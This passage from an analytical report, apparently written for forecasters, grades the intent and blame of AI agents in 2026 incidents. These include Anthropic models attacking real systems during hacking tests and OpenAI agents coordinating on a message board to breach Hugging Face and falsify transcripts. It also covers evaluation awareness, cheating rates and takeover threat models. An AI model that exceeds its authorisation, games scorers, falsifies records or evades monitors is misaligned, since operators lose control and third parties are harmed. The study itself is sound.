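| Purpose | It acts in order to cause the harm | It changes the doses to make patients ill | Its stated reasoning plans the harm, and it drops the act if the act would no longer cause harm |
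| Knowledge | It is practically certain of the harm but acts for another reason | It changes them to save stock, having noted that patients will fall ill | It conceals the act from its operator, or stops when told that somebody is watching |
| Recklessness | It recognises a serious risk and goes ahead | It changes them to save stock, having noted that patients might fall ill | It persists after a refusal, a warning or its own expression of doubt |
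| Negligence | It overlooks a risk that a careful agent would notice | It changes them without considering the patients | Its reasoning never mentions the risk, but it recognises the risk when shown the same evidence separately |

None of these signs is proof. Concealment, for instance, suggests that an agent knew its operator would object, but the agent may have known it was breaking a rule without expecting anyone to be hurt. A forecasting question therefore has to specify whether the grade applies to the harm or to the rule-breaking.

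Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner also provide a way to put a number on blame. They start with how much the action raised the probability of harm compared with an alternative:

**δ = max(0, P(harm | action taken) − P(harm | alternative))**

An agent is less to blame for a harm if preventing it would have required a great sacrifice. If Bob could have saved Tom only by dying himself, few people would blame him much for letting Tom die. An AI agent can usually prevent the harm by stopping and failing at its task, and avoiding that failure seems a poor excuse for endangering people.

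The probabilities are the agent's own estimates before it acts. When Anthropic's researchers paused a copy of the Mythos 5 incident and asked how likely it was that the target was real, the model answered 5%. If attacking a real target was certain to do harm and stopping was certain to prevent it, δ was 0.05. When the researchers asked why it was going ahead despite that 5%, the model lowered its estimate to 1–2% or less. On paper, that revision alone cut its blame by more than half.

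If a careful reader of the same evidence would have put the chance at 80%, the calculation would give 0.8. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner generally assume that the agent's beliefs are reasonable. Investigators have to check that assumption when a model's output includes the claim that its victims are simulated.

### Replaying real incidents

In July 2026 Anthropic described three of its incidents as closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models regularly called the internet a simulation in their written reasoning. The company has since concluded that this reasoning was biased and that it should not have made such strong claims about what the models believed. Its researchers based this conclusion partly on tests in which they cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had seen and let the model continue.

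Researchers first checked whether Mythos 5 could recognise evidence that its surroundings were real. They showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model, which rated 79% of the pieces as probably coming from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence as real in its reasoning for only about 1% of its actions.

The researchers then added signs that the target was real, just before the point where the model would commit to publishing the malicious software. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead in about 45% of runs, roughly as often as before, and continuing after recognising a risk is the usual sign of recklessness.

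The model stopped publishing the software by its original route only when it was told unambiguously that the system was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish in 22% of runs. This is evidence that the model was not trying to harm real people, since it gave up real targets once it could no longer treat them as simulated.

Reminders also worked, but only briefly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a message about the task's limits came immediately before its next action, but in only 40% when the message came three turns earlier. Because the effect faded so quickly, it is hard to say that the model had a settled intention either to obey or to disobey.

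Another model, Opus 4.7, had attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the exercise's fictional target. When questioned later, it answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but 75% of the time it claimed to have authorisation. Further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. A notice on the company's system prohibiting access cut the share of runs in which the model engaged with the system from about 69% to 23%, and a note from the operator cut that share to zero. Opus 4.7 seems to have been careless about permission rather than determined to act without it.

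An unreleased research model stopped attacking when it recognised a real company's name, which looked like restraint. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions in only 5.5% of runs, so the original outcome may have been luck. A resolver who had only the original log would probably have judged the model too favourably.

The research model's task became impossible when its original target shut down partway through. In another set of replays, the researchers offered it a way to end such a task without penalty, and it always took the offer within four turns of losing its target. By Ward and colleagues' test, this preference for another acceptable way to finish suggests that it broke into other systems to satisfy its assignment.

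The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran one hacking exercise 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs. In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and set up fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that researchers did not yet know when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

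Järviniemi and colleagues edited the summary of earlier work that Mythos 5 relied on, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. Once they had added about four, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would be harmful and out of bounds. But it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25 samples.

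Five other models also frequently attacked in circumstances where, when asked in separate runs, they said that attacking would harm real people. These answers don't establish that the models attacked knowingly, because a model that answers correctly when asked may not consider the question while it works. Depending on the model, its reasoning mentioned possible harm in only 11–57% of the runs in which it attacked. The remaining attacks look more like negligence, unless the model considered the harm without writing it down.

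Mythos 5 also gave more invalid reasons than any other model for thinking that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers use such assistants. All the invalid reasons the researchers found favoured continuing the task. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think the most likely motive was to complete the assignment.

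Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence in its own incidents. The fake accounts in the Institute's incident deceived the maintainer. This differs from deceiving the operator, because tricking a target is an ordinary part of hacking. Concealment appears to be common elsewhere. Of the 44 incidents in METR's catalogue, 25 involve some deception as well as overreach, although the catalogue covers only cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intentions.

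### How far the rates depend on the test

The same model can look dangerous in one test and harmless in another. The table compares three Anthropic models in four simulated tests.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: commits a severely harmful act in a hacking exercise that has no permitted solution | 82% | 31% | 33% |
| Järviniemi and colleagues: tries to deliver malicious code to an outsider | 60% | 1% | 0.3% |
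| Anthropic: tries to leave its sandbox during a coding or engineering task | 59% | 15% | 0% |
| Anthropic: attacks a simulated Hugging Face | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Opus 5 scored 31% in one hacking test and 1% in another. The tests counted different things, since Anthropic's test included creating a false identity. Anthropic also used an automated auditor that tried to draw out bad behaviour, and the company says the resulting rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. A forecaster can reasonably conclude that Mythos 5 was worse than its successors, but none of these percentages measures the chance of misbehaviour in ordinary work.

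Cheating rates also differ between models. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that the AI Security Institute ran each model 475 times and found cheating rates including 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 9.1% for Opus 4.7.

Cheating does not establish intention, and UK AISI counts any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, whether or not the model meant to deceive. When the Institute asked models about shortcuts they had attempted, the models called them wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so a resolver who required a confession or a stated plan would miss many cases.

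A low rate can still mean many events. An agent that cheated on 1% of a million tasks would cheat 10,000 times. Most of those cases might be trivial, and we can't tell from the rate alone how many could have hurt someone.

### When a model suspects a test

The results above may not reflect how models would behave in the real world. A model may behave worse if it thinks its surroundings are simulated, because nobody would be harmed, or better if it thinks its conduct is being tested. In Järviniemi and colleagues' 100 exercises, GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% may be too high as a guide to real behaviour.

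The possibility of an alignment test, one of conduct rather than skill, appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs. It appeared far more often in the reasoning of newer Anthropic models, which also misbehaved far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

If a model often suspects it is being tested, tests could miss most of its misbehaviour. Suppose it misbehaves in 10% of the runs where it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, testers will see misbehaviour in only 1% of all runs, a tenth of the rate they want to measure.

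That invented example is extreme, because a model may suspect a test and behave the same way anyway. Anthropic has examined models' internal activity for signs that awareness of a test shaped a choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company found such signs in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about whether this awareness made the model's behaviour better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, it is hard to know how far to trust a low rate of misbehaviour in the model's tests.

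### The case against reading motives into tests

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield et al., 2025) compares research on AI scheming with 1960s and 1970s attempts to teach apes human language. Some ape researchers relied on striking anecdotes, lacked proper control conditions and described behaviour in human terms that the evidence did not support. Summerfield and colleagues see the same habits in AI research, where a vivid transcript can persuade readers that a model has a hidden plan.

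Tests of shutdown resistance show why this criticism matters. In 2025 Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them that their computer would shut down before they had finished. Some models sabotaged the shutdown, which many people took as a sign of self-preservation. Researchers at Google DeepMind replied that the instructions were ambiguous, because the models also had problems to finish. When they stated clearly that shutdown took priority, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later found other models that sometimes resisted even when told not to interfere.

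The 2026 replays address much of this criticism. Researchers compared edited transcripts with unedited ones over many repeated runs and reported rates. Their conclusions are also more modest than claims of scheming, since both organisations think the models were trying to finish their assignments.

Some of the sceptics' objections still hold. Other AI models graded much of the behaviour, and small changes to a question changed the answers. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models. The replays also began partway through a run, so a model may have been continuing a pattern from earlier in the run.

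The criticism also applies to innocent explanations. In July, Anthropic said its models had believed they were in a simulation. That statement relied on the models' own words, much as an alarming story about a scheming AI might. A resolver should be equally wary of transcripts that suggest innocent or harmful intent.

### Did the Hugging Face agents know?

*Concrete Evaluations to Investigate the OpenAI Model That Hacked Hugging Face* proposes experiments for anyone with full access to OpenAI's model. To find out whether the model knew that OpenAI did not want it to attack another company, researchers would tell it that they were watching its progress closely. If it then misbehaved less, that would be evidence that it knew.

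In this experiment, a warning about being watched may also remind the model of the rules, and a plain reminder was enough to stop Mythos 5 in 90% of runs. Researchers should therefore also test a reminder that doesn't mention watching. If both messages work equally well, the model may have lost track of its limits. If the warning works much better, the model probably understood its limits and changed its behavior to avoid being caught.

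Other proposals test what the model was trying to achieve. Researchers could train it on invented documents about a law under which a model that hacks a company might be deleted, then see whether it still hacks one. They could have it manage beds at a simulated hospital with an occupancy target, and see how far it would go to report success. They could make it believe that one action earns a high score while another gets it released. A model that chose release over the high score would be pursuing something beyond the test, which would be more worrying for forecasts of power-seeking.

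Anthropic tested whether its own models would carry out a simplified version of the attack. None of its released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face, but a version of Opus 4.8 deliberately trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking did so in 38% of runs. This makes it plausible that a learned habit of gaming scores could lead to such an attack without any wish to do harm, but it does not show that OpenAI's agents acted for that reason.

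### Behaviour that researchers set out to elicit

Most forecasting questions exclude misbehaviour that researchers deliberately provoke, because otherwise anyone who wanted a question to resolve Yes could write a more tempting test or run more tests. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, 500 independent runs have a 99% chance of producing at least one example. Anthropic also doesn't know how often the conditions in its tests, such as an impossible task with unclear permissions, arise in ordinary use.

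Forecasting questions that count only real events leave out useful information from tests. Misbehaviour provoked in a test is often the earliest evidence of a problem, and if the developer then fixes the problem, it may never show up in real events. Tests also have a known number of attempts, whereas nobody knows how many ordinary tasks agents complete for each incident that becomes public.

It can be unclear which tests the exclusion covers. The AI Security Institute's original exercise measured hacking skill. The Institute deliberately left internet access on, but it was not testing whether models would attack strangers. Its 100 later exercises did test that, using imaginary victims. A rule that excludes only harm confined to the test would count the original exercise but not the later ones. Forecasters can still use the excluded results when they choose a probability, just as car insurers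 can learn from crash tests without counting them as accidents.

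## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Several of those tests were meant to explain a real event, in which OpenAI's agents left a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face. It is the best-documented case of its kind. Hugging Face described the attack before it knew who was behind it, and on 26 August 2026 OpenAI and a team of outside investigators each published a long report. The accounts match on nearly all the facts, but people who accept those facts still disagree about whether the event was a freak accident in a test or a large step towards an AI takeover.

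### Two months of warnings

According to OpenAI's technical report, the incident began during ordinary training. On 12 May, an agent needed a file it could not access, so it left a request in an internal service that supplied agents with software. Other agents did the same, and the service began to work as a message board, which OpenAI had not planned.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving each other messages |
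| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the same service; around this time an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 26 June | Agents in a hacking evaluation gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff let the evaluation continue |
| 4–7 July | The service fails under the agents' traffic; OpenAI discovers the compromise, rebuilds the service and resumes testing |
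| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by an unknown party |
| 19–20 July | Agents break into more of OpenAI's own systems and set off an alarm; OpenAI then connects its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |

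The alert of 27 June was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation and saw that its agents were using the service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run was unnecessary. Even after the service broke down a week later, the incident response leaders did not realise that the message board existed or why it mattered. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

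Rebuilding the service fixed the known vulnerability and wiped the old messages. But in the next round of tests, OpenAI used its research model, which it had trained during the weeks when agents had the message board and a route to the internet. Agents found new ways to get both within about a day.

### A test that some agents could not pass

In the evaluation, ExploitGym, each agent gets a program with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to retrieve a secret piece of text. In OpenAI's internal tests, 198 of the 898 tasks had not been solved by any model, and some of those 198 are probably impossible.

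Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that, within hours of starting the new message board, the stuck agents had worked out how to produce the secret text for any task. But the agents had read a paper about the test and believed that an automated scorer would check how they had obtained the text. OpenAI had set up no such check, so they could have earned full marks by submitting what they had. Instead, they spent days trying to defeat the check they imagined, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, had described the attack as an attempt to steal the answers, a natural reading in July, before anyone outside OpenAI had seen the transcripts.

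OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in five days. They divided up the work and followed coordinators. Some agents that were nearly out of time took risks that could ruin their own scores, because the others would learn from the result.

About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours, more than 90% joined quickly. That rate is weaker evidence of how a typical agent would behave than it seems, because agents usually found the board while looking for ways to cheat, and each could see that hundreds of others were taking part.

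The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and took full control of at least one. They downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for the company's internal network and staff messaging system. They went from running code on one server to having administrator access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an attack run "end to end" by AI agents, but the company did not know which model the agents used or who had sent them. It assumed that an attacker had either bypassed a commercial model's safeguards or used an open model without any. Someone resolving a forecasting question on 17 July would reasonably have called the event a crime committed with AI as a tool. That day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's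 data.

### What the investigators could see

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. They believe these agents produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board.

The investigators originally planned a two-day visit to work with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. Each return visit changed the report substantially. Cotra later wrote that they discovered the agents' efforts to falsify transcripts only on their second-to-last day, so a shorter investigation could easily have missed one of the most important findings.

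Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do most of the reading. It made errors and often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reading about. In one case its summary did not make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had misled them on purpose. They could not question the research model that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down.

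OpenAI also set the limits of the investigation. Wijk and colleagues did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how far they had got into the two companies' systems. OpenAI could remove confidential information, but the investigators say the report notes any removal that was important to their conclusions. Their only payment was free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. They also admit that their worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their drafting decisions.

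Their report is therefore strong evidence about what the agents did and said between 7 and 13 July, but much weaker evidence about how often agents behave like this. It barely covers what happened inside OpenAI the following week.

### Capability and intention

The intrusion would pass any sensible capability threshold, because the agents carried it out. Epoch AI counted at least three previously unknown security flaws among those the agents used. In earlier tests, the UK AI Security Institute had already found that GPT-5.6 Sol could consistently take over a realistic simulation of a company's network, a job it estimated would take human experts several working days.

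But Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached milestones that a single agent of similar skill probably could not have reached, even with much more time. A forecasting question whose threshold is based on tests of one agent alone could therefore exclude a group much more dangerous than any of its members.

The agents' reasoning shows they knew the attack was out of bounds. One wrote that "the user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", and another decided to continue because its task was impossible and other agents were doing it. The break-in counts as purposeful under the grades of intention used for the controlled tests. The agents do not seem to have wanted to hurt Hugging Face, so under those grades they probably caused the harm knowingly or recklessly.

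An AI analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help their peers. The categories overlap, and the investigators did not check the labels closely. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help and hoped to find something useful.

A few agents held back. One refused to take part, and another would not delete or restart Hugging Face's servers, although it kept using its stolen access. A third vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to some data because it considered this manipulative. But only three to six agents considered telling a human what was going on, and none did.

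The message board also complicates the usual requirement that nobody asked for the behaviour. Agents received assignments from one another and may have treated them as instructions. An OpenAI researcher suggested that this came from training them to collaborate. Forecasting question writers should specify that an instruction from another AI does not count as a person's request. Otherwise, a resolver might decide that most of the 700 agents were following instructions.

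Deception is harder to judge. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues assessed, an agent falsified the record of what it had done. All the examples they found were small and obvious trials, but they may have missed subtler ones. The agents' stated aim was always to fool the automated scorer, and they rarely discussed hiding anything from people. That weakens the case that the event met California's definition of deception, although a lawyer could argue that the scorer was one of OpenAI's controls.

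OpenAI reported that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This seems to contradict the 7%, but the two may use different definitions of affecting a log. Nobody found an agent that had successfully rewritten an old entry, but some entries are false because the agent faked the action as it happened. A forecasting question that requires "falsified logs" needs to specify whether entries for faked actions count.

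### The damage and what ended it

The intrusion was a harmful incident as well as a possible close call. On 20 July, before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI, the automated monitor behind the OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026) described it as direct harm to property. (The page warns that its labels are not the OECD's official view.)

There is no sign that anyone was hurt, and neither company's report includes a figure for the losses. Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. OpenAI says the activity did not affect its customers' data or its products. That statement does not cover Hugging Face's users, and OpenAI's report describes agents downloading a private file from one user's account.

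Most of the agents stopped at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, including all eleven that the analysis identified as the attack's main coordinators. Nobody has publicly explained why. The agents had not been discussing a shared deadline, so Wijk and colleagues think an outside process probably ended the runs unexpectedly. Under aviation's test, OpenAI would not get credit for the stop unless that process was a safeguard that would work again. Hugging Face's detection and lockout on 13 July were a real defence, but the attack had shrunk by then.

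OpenAI's own defences responded even later, and slowly. On 19 July, agents were breaking into more of the company's research systems. Some of these agents ran on a third model and used keys that earlier agents had left behind. The alarm went off at 12:03 UTC, but responders didn't begin stopping the tests until 17:37. The agents gained some of their deepest access in between. Within four hours of the alarm, they had read hundreds of stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that raised it, and had taken control of an underlying machine.

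OpenAI says the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the alert of 27 June also reached people, and they let the run continue. A more relevant change is that teams are now expected to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

### An escape without self-exfiltration

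The agents escaped, but as far as anyone has shown, their weights stayed on OpenAI's computers. So once OpenAI knew what the agents were doing, it could stop them by ending the tests. That would not have been enough if copies had been running elsewhere.

OpenAI's report lists in detail what the agents reached and does not mention any theft of weights, but it doesn't explicitly rule one out. The outside investigators did not examine the events of 19 July, when a theft from OpenAI would have been most plausible. OpenAI had locked down the weights of the research model's family by 23 July, apart from one version that it found and shut down six days later. In September, forecasters on Metaculus thought it unlikely that anyone would confirm a theft by the end of the year. A resolver should treat self-exfiltration as unproven, which for most questions means resolving No.

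Agents can cause a lasting loss of control without self-exfiltrating if they stay hidden on their developer's own computers, which are already powerful enough to run them. The agents of 19 July did a crude version of this when they regained administrator access using what earlier agents had left in a shared store. OpenAI had not yet noticed the earlier agents' access.

### An outlier, a test score or half a takeover

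OpenAI calls the event misaligned behaviour in an "outlier scenario". It says three unusual things coincided: some tasks were impossible, the model was trained to be very persistent, and messages from other agents drew it away from its goal. The data support the point about impossible tasks well. The 198 unsolved tasks were 22% of the evaluation but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

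OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack outside systems during the evaluation can fall more than a hundredfold when it runs with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. That may not be enough when a company runs very many agents. If, for example, 5% of 20,000 agents would attack in the original conditions, a hundredfold reduction would cut the number of attackers from 1,000 to ten. In July, a single agent's message started the main board, and the others joined because they found it.

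The strongest evidence against the outlier reading comes from OpenAI's earlier training runs. The message boards started in May, in runs that had nothing to do with hacking, after ordinary tasks turned out to depend on missing files. OODA Loop's *What Happened* argues that the models did not have "the excuse" of being in a cyber evaluation and that OpenAI went on to train them on the results. OpenAI's report confirms that some agents earned rewards for cheating and for probing their surroundings, and that both behaviors became more common during training that contributed to the research model. Broken tasks are also common outside tests, so an agent that reacts badly to missing files will have many occasions to do so.

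Even if OpenAI is right that the incident was an outlier, we learn little from that about its closeness (how likely severe harm was to follow), because "outlier" describes how often such incidents happen. A rare incident can still come close to causing severe harm, as when a plane nearly crashes in a once-in-a-century storm.

Others stress that OpenAI had switched safeguards off and that the agents only wanted a good score. Willison's summary puts both facts at the front. Hamiel (2026), in *Some Thoughts on the OpenAI/HuggingFace Incident*, urged people in cybersecurity to step back from the alarm and put the event in perspective. Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. (That clears the company of planning the attack but leaves the agents' motives open.)

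The main missing safeguards were filters that block dangerous hacking requests. Wijk and colleagues think these would probably have stopped many of the agents' actions, which is a good reason to expect fewer attacks by the products that customers use. But the filters were switched off and could not have kept this event from getting worse, so an analyst judging how close it came to a worse outcome has to leave them out.

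The agents' goal is a better argument for low closeness, because an agent that wants a good score has no obvious reason to destroy Hugging Face's servers or poison the models that people download from it. But the agents went beyond reasonable limits in pursuing that goal. They attacked a company to get past a check that did not exist, and some gave up their own chances of a good score to help the group. If they had believed that tampering with a public model would fool the scorer, it isn't clear that many would have refused.

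After working on the investigation, Ajeya Cotra gave the most alarming judgement, describing the attack as feeling "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". Clark (2026) quotes this in *Import AI 471*, along with the route such a takeover would follow, "first taking over the AI company". For comparison, the known cases from six months earlier involved single agents that edited a test or looked up an answer file. The new case involved more than a thousand agents working together for days on a shared plan to deceive their scorer.

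Cotra thinks that another jump of this size could lead agents to set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company, and that they will probably be capable of it within six months. They could then recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect them. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could end up controlling the company at a time when governments and armies depended on the same models.

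This does not mean that the July event had a 50% chance of ending in takeover. We can infer very little about the chance of a takeover from the share of steps that agents have completed. Suppose a takeover needs ten steps and the agents have completed six. They will finish 41% of the time if each remaining step has an 80% chance of success, but only about once in 600 attempts if each has a 20% chance.

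Cotra's argument is best read as a forecast about later agents. The July agents left tens of thousands of messages where anyone at OpenAI could have found them, and Cotra agrees that they were not trying hard to be sneaky. They could have been much harder to catch if they had guarded against human investigators as much as against the scorer. The forecast depends on how likely a future group of agents is to try to evade human investigators, and the July transcripts are weak evidence about that.

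Both sides have called the intrusion a warning. Cotra said on the Dwarkesh Podcast (*Ajeya Cotra*) that it "might be the clearest warning shot we ever get", and Muncaster (2026), in the Infosecurity Magazine article *OpenAI*, reports that OpenAI also called it a "warning shot". This is hard to reconcile with the view that the intrusion was an outlier, since an event that needs a rare coincidence gives little warning of what comes next. OpenAI has since moved somewhat towards its critics' view. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, updated in September, OpenAI says it first saw the event mainly as a security problem and now attributes it to misaligned strategies for solving hard tasks. It still describes the intrusion as the most severe activity of this kind that it has found from its models.

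### How close it came

Much of the disagreement goes away once people say which harm they mean. The ratings below are rough judgements based on the published evidence and apply to the July agents as they were.

| Severe harm | What still stood in the way | Closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody dies | The agents had no known access to systems that control anyone's physical safety | Very low |
| Harmful code or models reach many of Hugging Face's users | The agents' lack of interest, Hugging Face's checks on changes to its code, and its security staff | Low, but very uncertain |
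| Agents keep a hidden presence inside OpenAI for months | OpenAI's alarm, and the agents' failure to hide from people | Moderate |
| AI agents take over OpenAI and then seize wider power | All of the above and many further steps | Very low |

The second row is uncertain because the agents came closer to that outcome than their goal required. On 13 July they changed one of Hugging Face's private code repositories and proposed a further change, which ran in an automated test. The proposal was closed without becoming part of the company's software. Nobody has published an estimate of whether a determined attempt would have succeeded, and Hugging Face is probably the only organisation that could make one.

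The third row deserves the highest rating because OpenAI's defences had already failed several times. The company missed the significance of the message board for about two months, and it learned of its agents' attack on Hugging Face only because different agents set off an alarm. Quieter agents might have continued for much longer, but the same transcripts suggest that these agents were not trying to stay hidden from OpenAI's staff.

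Several of these ratings could change depending on why most of the agents stopped on 12 July, which is unknown. If a time limit or another routine control stopped them, OpenAI had a safeguard it could rely on and strengthen. If a server happened to crash, hundreds of agents with administrator access to another company's machines stopped by chance, and the attack could otherwise have continued at full strength until Hugging Face shut them out the next day.

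## Accident, negligence or deliberate action: the borderline cases

OpenAI's staff let a hacking test continue after an alert. In the next round of testing, agents attacked Hugging Face although they knew that nobody had authorised it. Classifying the event as only "human error" or only "misalignment" would omit part of what happened. The AI and its operator can both be at fault, so each needs a separate grade.

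The AI is **mistaken** if it misjudges the facts or its limits, **reckless** if it carries on despite clear signs that it may be breaking a rule, and **knowing** if it understands that the act is unauthorised and does it anyway. These grades apply to the rule-breaking itself, regardless of the consequences the AI expected.

The operator is **careful** if it took the precautions that competent operators were taking at the time, **negligent** if it left out an important one, and **complicit** if it asked for the act or knowingly let it go on.

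| | Careful operator | Negligent operator | Complicit operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistaken AI** | Google's coding agent destroys a user's files after misreading an error | Anthropic's research model attacks a real company, then stops when it realises | Hackers tell Claude that their attack is an authorised test |
| **Reckless AI** | No clear case | Two other Claude models attack real systems; one tries to plant code in a public project; another sends police a false tip | No clear case |
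| **Knowing AI** | An OpenAI model posts its work publicly against instructions (arguable) | The Hugging Face intrusion; OpenAI's agents take over a German wiki; Replit's agent deletes a database | No clear case |

Most of the cases involve negligent operators (the middle column), so excluding these operators would remove nearly all of the cases. If complicit operators were excluded, the only cases removed would be crimes that people commit with AI. The careful column may be nearly empty because precautions work, or because few operators took enough of them.

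The operator is not always the developer. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, lists Anthropic as both developer and deployer of a model that attacked a company during Anthropic's own tests. It lists Anthropic only as a developer in the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) case, where AISI was the operator. Anthropic still bears some responsibility for how its model behaved, and the grid records this as the AI's grade.

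### Why "human error or misalignment?" is a false choice

Most of these incidents needed an operator who left a way out and an agent that misused it:

**expected incidents = runs × share of runs with a way out × rate at which agents misuse it**

Suppose a company runs 10,000 tests, leaves 2% of them open to the internet by mistake, and uses an agent that attacks strangers in 10% of the open ones. The company should expect 20 attacks. It could prevent all 20 by sealing every test or by using an agent that never attacks strangers. Human error and misalignment therefore each account for all of the attacks, so it makes no sense to ask how the blame divides between them.

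AISI's tests come close to an experiment on this point. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, seven models worked on hacking exercises with the internet open and the developers' filters against hacking switched off. Agents acted against outsiders in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 and none of the other five models' 44. AISI's lapses were much the same throughout, so most of the difference probably comes from the models. (The runs were not fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.)

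Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no filters attacked real targets. That is a fair criticism of AISI, but no agent did so in 112 of the 122 runs.

An operator's negligence can also affect how much we can learn about the AI from an incident. If the operator only leaves a connection open, the agent's choice to attack somebody through it is still good evidence about the agent. The same attack is weaker evidence if the operator also gave the agent false information, because a well-behaved agent might have believed it. Anthropic's tests involved both an open connection and false information.

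### Anthropic's hacking tests

A company called Irregular built the tests in which Claude models reached real systems. The instructions incorrectly stated that Claude had no internet access, and they set no limits on where it could search for the secret text it had to find. Neither Irregular nor Anthropic knew that the connection was open.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to write "You should not access the internet" rather than "You do not have internet access". The wording affects fault because an agent that goes online after reading the first sentence has disobeyed an instruction, while one that was given the second has only discovered that the statement is false.

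Opus 4.7 did the most damage, taking credentials and reaching several hundred rows of live data in its four runs against the real company. Anthropic found that the model recognised in all four runs that the system was real. In two of them, it reasoned that the company must be part of the exercise. It almost never checked this assumption, so its behaviour is better described as reckless than mistaken. The company lost control of its data, so this was a harmful incident as well as a possible close call.

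Mythos 5 is harder to grade because its apparent beliefs changed during the run. Early on, it reasoned that publishing its malicious software on the real internet would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided that the setting was staged, partly because the systems showed a date in 2026. Anthropic later questioned copies of the model from different points in the run. Copies from shortly after it committed to its plan acknowledged a possible effect on real systems in up to about 88% of their answers, but copies from the point when it published the software almost never did.

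It seems right to judge an agent by what it recognised when it committed to the plan, unless it later learned something that should have stopped it. People don't usually excuse a drunk driver who honestly felt sober at midnight, because the driver chose to drink at eight. By this standard Mythos 5 was at least reckless, though a resolver who looked only at the moment of publication might call it mistaken.

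It is less clear whether the model acted knowingly. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest in its reasoning. But the model acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, and in 13% otherwise. This suggests its answers depended partly on who would see them.

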